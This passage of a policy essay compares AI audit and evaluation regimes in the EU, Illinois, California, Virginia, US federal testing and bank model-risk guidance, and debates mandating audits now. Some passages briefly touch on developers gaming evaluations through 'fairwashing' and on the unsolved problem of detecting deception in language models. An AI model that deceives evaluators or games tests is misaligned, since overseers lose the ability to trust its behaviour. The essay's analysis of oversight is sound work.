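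The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, makes it easier to test the outputs of high-risk AI systems for bias. It gives employers and other users of these systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without that basis, a bank might have had a record of every decision its hiring tool made but no lawful way to compare the results across ethnic groups.

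The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to hiring software and other stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Union's reasons for the changes included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

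The Omnibus also allows notified bodies that already assess products under other EU laws to assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. This permission expires about six months before the rules for such products apply. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (*Article 55*, Future of Life Institute's copy). They must also attack their own models to find faults and document the results.

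Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluations to follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name any. These two requirements conflict somewhat, because a test that has been around long enough to become standard may no longer challenge the newest models. METR, for example, had to replace its tasks within a year. The Article also doesn't require an outside evaluator.

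The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* partly fills that gap. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers covered by Article 55. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models as well, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

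The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and negotiates the terms. If it offers too little time or access, every suitable evaluator may decline. The code also leaves the level of access to be judged case by case.

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check the developer's compliance when the documents the office has obtained are not enough to assess it, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can fine a developer that refuses access.

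Detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow the Commission to request much more than query access. It can request source code, weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, up to the full access that the developer's employees have. But it may request only what suits the purpose of the evaluation, so queries alone could be enough for a simple question, such as whether a model refuses a certain kind of request.

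The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the Commission's tests, so the developer can't collect the questions and train its next model on them. Turning off logging doesn't fully prevent fairwashing, so the Commission would still need a second source of answers, such as ordinary accounts.

When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer under evaluation can object to the choice. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission must decide, for example, whether a team that recently worked inside OpenAI is independent enough to test a rival.

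The regulation doesn't prescribe a test method. It sets out when the developer can see the Commission's file and how to protect business secrets, but it creates no general duty to publish an evaluation's results, so customers may learn little unless the Commission decides to tell them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The EU's code only encourages independent audits. The Illinois requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

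The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and one company's may be stricter than another's, so two clean audits don't show that two models are equally safe.

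This is mostly an audit of procedures, but it could lead to testing. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor checking a developer's statement that its model can't help a novice make a weapon needs evidence about the model's behaviour, either from the developer's tests or from new ones.

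The Act gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It doesn't mention queries, weights or fine-tuning. An auditor could argue that testing the model is necessary, and a developer could reply that a model is not a "material". The developer may also insist on confidentiality and on-site review, and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions can protect secrets, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

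The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike accountants, AI auditors don't have such standards, so early auditors will have considerable freedom to choose the method.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits like those METR used, or a separate consulting contract, would disqualify an auditor.

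The reporting rules are better. The report must describe the method and the information reviewed, list the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and identify material departures from the law. That covers much of what Staufer and colleagues wanted on an audit card. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

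The developer can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The Act lets the agency and the attorney general request the report, but only "with redactions". Officials may therefore have to rely on an audit without a clear right under this provision to see its most important evidence. A better rule would have protected secrets from the public but let the regulator read the full report.

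According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person harmed by a model can't sue a developer under that law for skipping an audit.

### Registering auditors in California and Virginia

California and Virginia have focused first on auditors. In the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott describes two California laws enacted in 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check whether a developer follows the law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit.

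Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs the legislature's technology commission to study the licensing of such organisations and recommend a law. Barcott expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

As Barcott describes them, none of these laws requires a developer to undergo an audit or gives an auditor any access. They also leave open whether output tests are enough, which California's working groups could decide. The Transparency Coalition favours such laws, and its staff testified at hearings on the California bills, so its expectations may be optimistic.

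A registry would help a buyer find out who did an audit, and the state could presumably remove an auditor who did bad work. Registration doesn't show that an auditor's methods detect anything. The ban on unregistered auditors could also do harm if California interprets "audit" broadly. ProPublica's study of COMPAS and the Gender Shades study of face analysis came from outsiders whom no company had hired. A journalist who sends a chatbot 400 questions should not have to register first, and the state could avoid this by limiting the ban to people who sell audits.

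### Federal testing in the United States

The US government has tested unreleased models since 2024, when NIST's AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

Government testers have sometimes had more than black-box access. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had given US and UK government testers internal documents, scores from the classifiers that block dangerous content, and versions of its systems without safeguards. But they had this access because Anthropic agreed to it.

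In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

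The White House has not published the testing framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what access the testers get, which methods they use, what result would count as a failure, or whether a model's answers could block its release. The government has good reason to hide test questions about weapons or hacking, but much less reason to hide the error measures and access rules, which NIST publishes for its face recognition tests.

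Desai fairly criticizes the White House accord of 29 September 2026 for calling for outside auditors without defining who qualifies. A developer could meet that requirement with an experienced team that has employee-like access, or with a consultant who spends a week reading its policies. Illinois at least requires auditors to have relevant experience and bars financial interests.

Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state finds equivalent. To qualify, the law or document must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A voluntary framework, or an accord that doesn't define "auditor", would have difficulty meeting that condition.

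The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. This would give the government a legal right to white-box and outside-the-box access that its agreements with developers don't provide.

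The more modest VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance. These would help most with methods and qualifications. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### Models that banks buy without seeing the code

Bank supervisors have long dealt with black-box models. Banks buy models that predict which borrowers will default or which payments are fraudulent, and the vendors often keep the code secret. US regulators acknowledged this in guidance issued in 2011 and told banks they might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs) and on comparison with other models.

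The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still applies the same principles. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, and keep checking that the model is accurate and suits its purpose. The bank's own staff or outsiders can do the validation.

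The main black-box method is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default, or 200 loans, and 260 do. If defaults are independent, the standard error is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so the result is more than four standard errors above the prediction. The bank has strong evidence that something is wrong without having seen a line of code. It doesn't yet know whether the model is at fault, because a recession can make many borrowers default at once.

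The bank doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its default records can't show whether the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers. Employers have the same problem with applicants rejected by hiring tools. This is one reason to ask for information about a model's design and development data as well as its outcomes.

The regulators also accept that examining a model's theory isn't always practical. In those cases, banks can use other assessments, such as interpretability measures or a comparison with another model. The regulators therefore allow black-box evidence and let banks rely heavily on it when the vendor withholds everything else, but they don't treat it as sufficient in principle.

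The guidance does not require an outside audit or accredit reviewers. It calls for reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Standing is easy to overlook in AI audits. An outside auditor can find a serious fault in a hiring tool and have no power to make anyone fix it.

This approach keeps the bank responsible for a model it bought. A bank can't excuse bad lending by saying the vendor kept the code secret, so it has a reason to demand evidence before signing the contract. Large banks have enough bargaining power to get some evidence. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

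The 2026 guidance is not enforceable. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore apply it to a statistical model that scores loans, but must rely on its general risk controls for a chatbot that advises customers.

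The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Daily Record (2026) noted that such a request imposes no rules but helps regulators decide whether to act. Even the regulators with the most experience of secret models have not yet decided how banks should validate a language model.

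### When black-box results are enough

The regimes differ in what they want to establish, so the same test results play different roles:

| Regime | Role of black-box results | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | Supply the required rates and ratios | Nearly |
| EU rules for hiring software | Part of the provider's own assessment, or grounds for a complaint | No |
| EU notified bodies | One step in a longer examination | No |
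| European Commission evaluations | One of several kinds of evidence it can collect | Possibly, for a narrow question |
| Illinois audits | May help to check a developer's statements | No |
| US bank guidance | Show how a purchased model performs | No, but they may be the main evidence |

O'Neil could reasonably reply that regulators ask for documents because the laws they enforce require them. If a law only forbade unequal treatment, output tests might be enough to enforce it. That seems right for hiring software, where a regulator can obtain real decisions and measure any difference in treatment. The argument is less convincing for laws about catastrophic risk, which aim to prevent events that may never have appeared in any output.

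Most of these rules are much more specific about access or independence than about whether the test works. Illinois requires an auditor to describe the method but not to report how often that method finds known faults. The Commission can obtain a model's weights without first showing that its tools can detect deception in them. Technical standards may add requirements to show that tests work, but for now a regulator can accept an audit that meets every legal condition even if its detection rate is unknown.

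### Waiting for better methods or requiring audits now

Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Miranda Bogen and Matt O'Shaughnessy give some support to those who would wait. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), they note that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise. But they add that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

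A weak audit can be worse than none if people trust it. A developer could present a clean result as official proof of safety even if the method misses most hidden faults. Under the Illinois law, it might also cite that result as evidence that its public statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies would spend money on these audits, and the few competent evaluators would have less time to improve their methods.

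Supporters of a mandate can reply that much of an audit doesn't depend on new science. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it released a model that exceeded its own threshold, and whether its public summary matches its internal results. Outsiders can't check these things by querying a chatbot, and a developer has little reason to disclose bad results. Companies are releasing models now, so waiting for better science leaves developers to judge their own work.

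A legal duty can also create demand for audits, and that revenue can fund auditor training and test development. MultiState notes that Illinois's 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. Few developers will pay for an inspection they can avoid, so if legislators wait until there are enough auditors, companies may never train them.

The EU's experience partly supports both sides. In 2024 its AI Act set a date for high-risk systems to comply, but the technical standards still came late, and legislators postponed the date for hiring software by 16 months. Setting a deadline therefore did not ensure that the methods would be ready. But the delay also exempts hiring tools from these duties until December 2027, including tools an auditor could have tested with simple arithmetic, partly because standards for the whole range of high-risk systems were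 not ready.

A legislature would do better to require audits and access now, but not let a clean result count in the company's favour until the auditor has shown that the method finds known faults. For hiring tools, auditors could soon meet that condition by measuring gaps planted in test software. For deception in language models, they can't yet meet it in general, so a clean report should describe what the auditor tried and carry no presumption that the model is safe.
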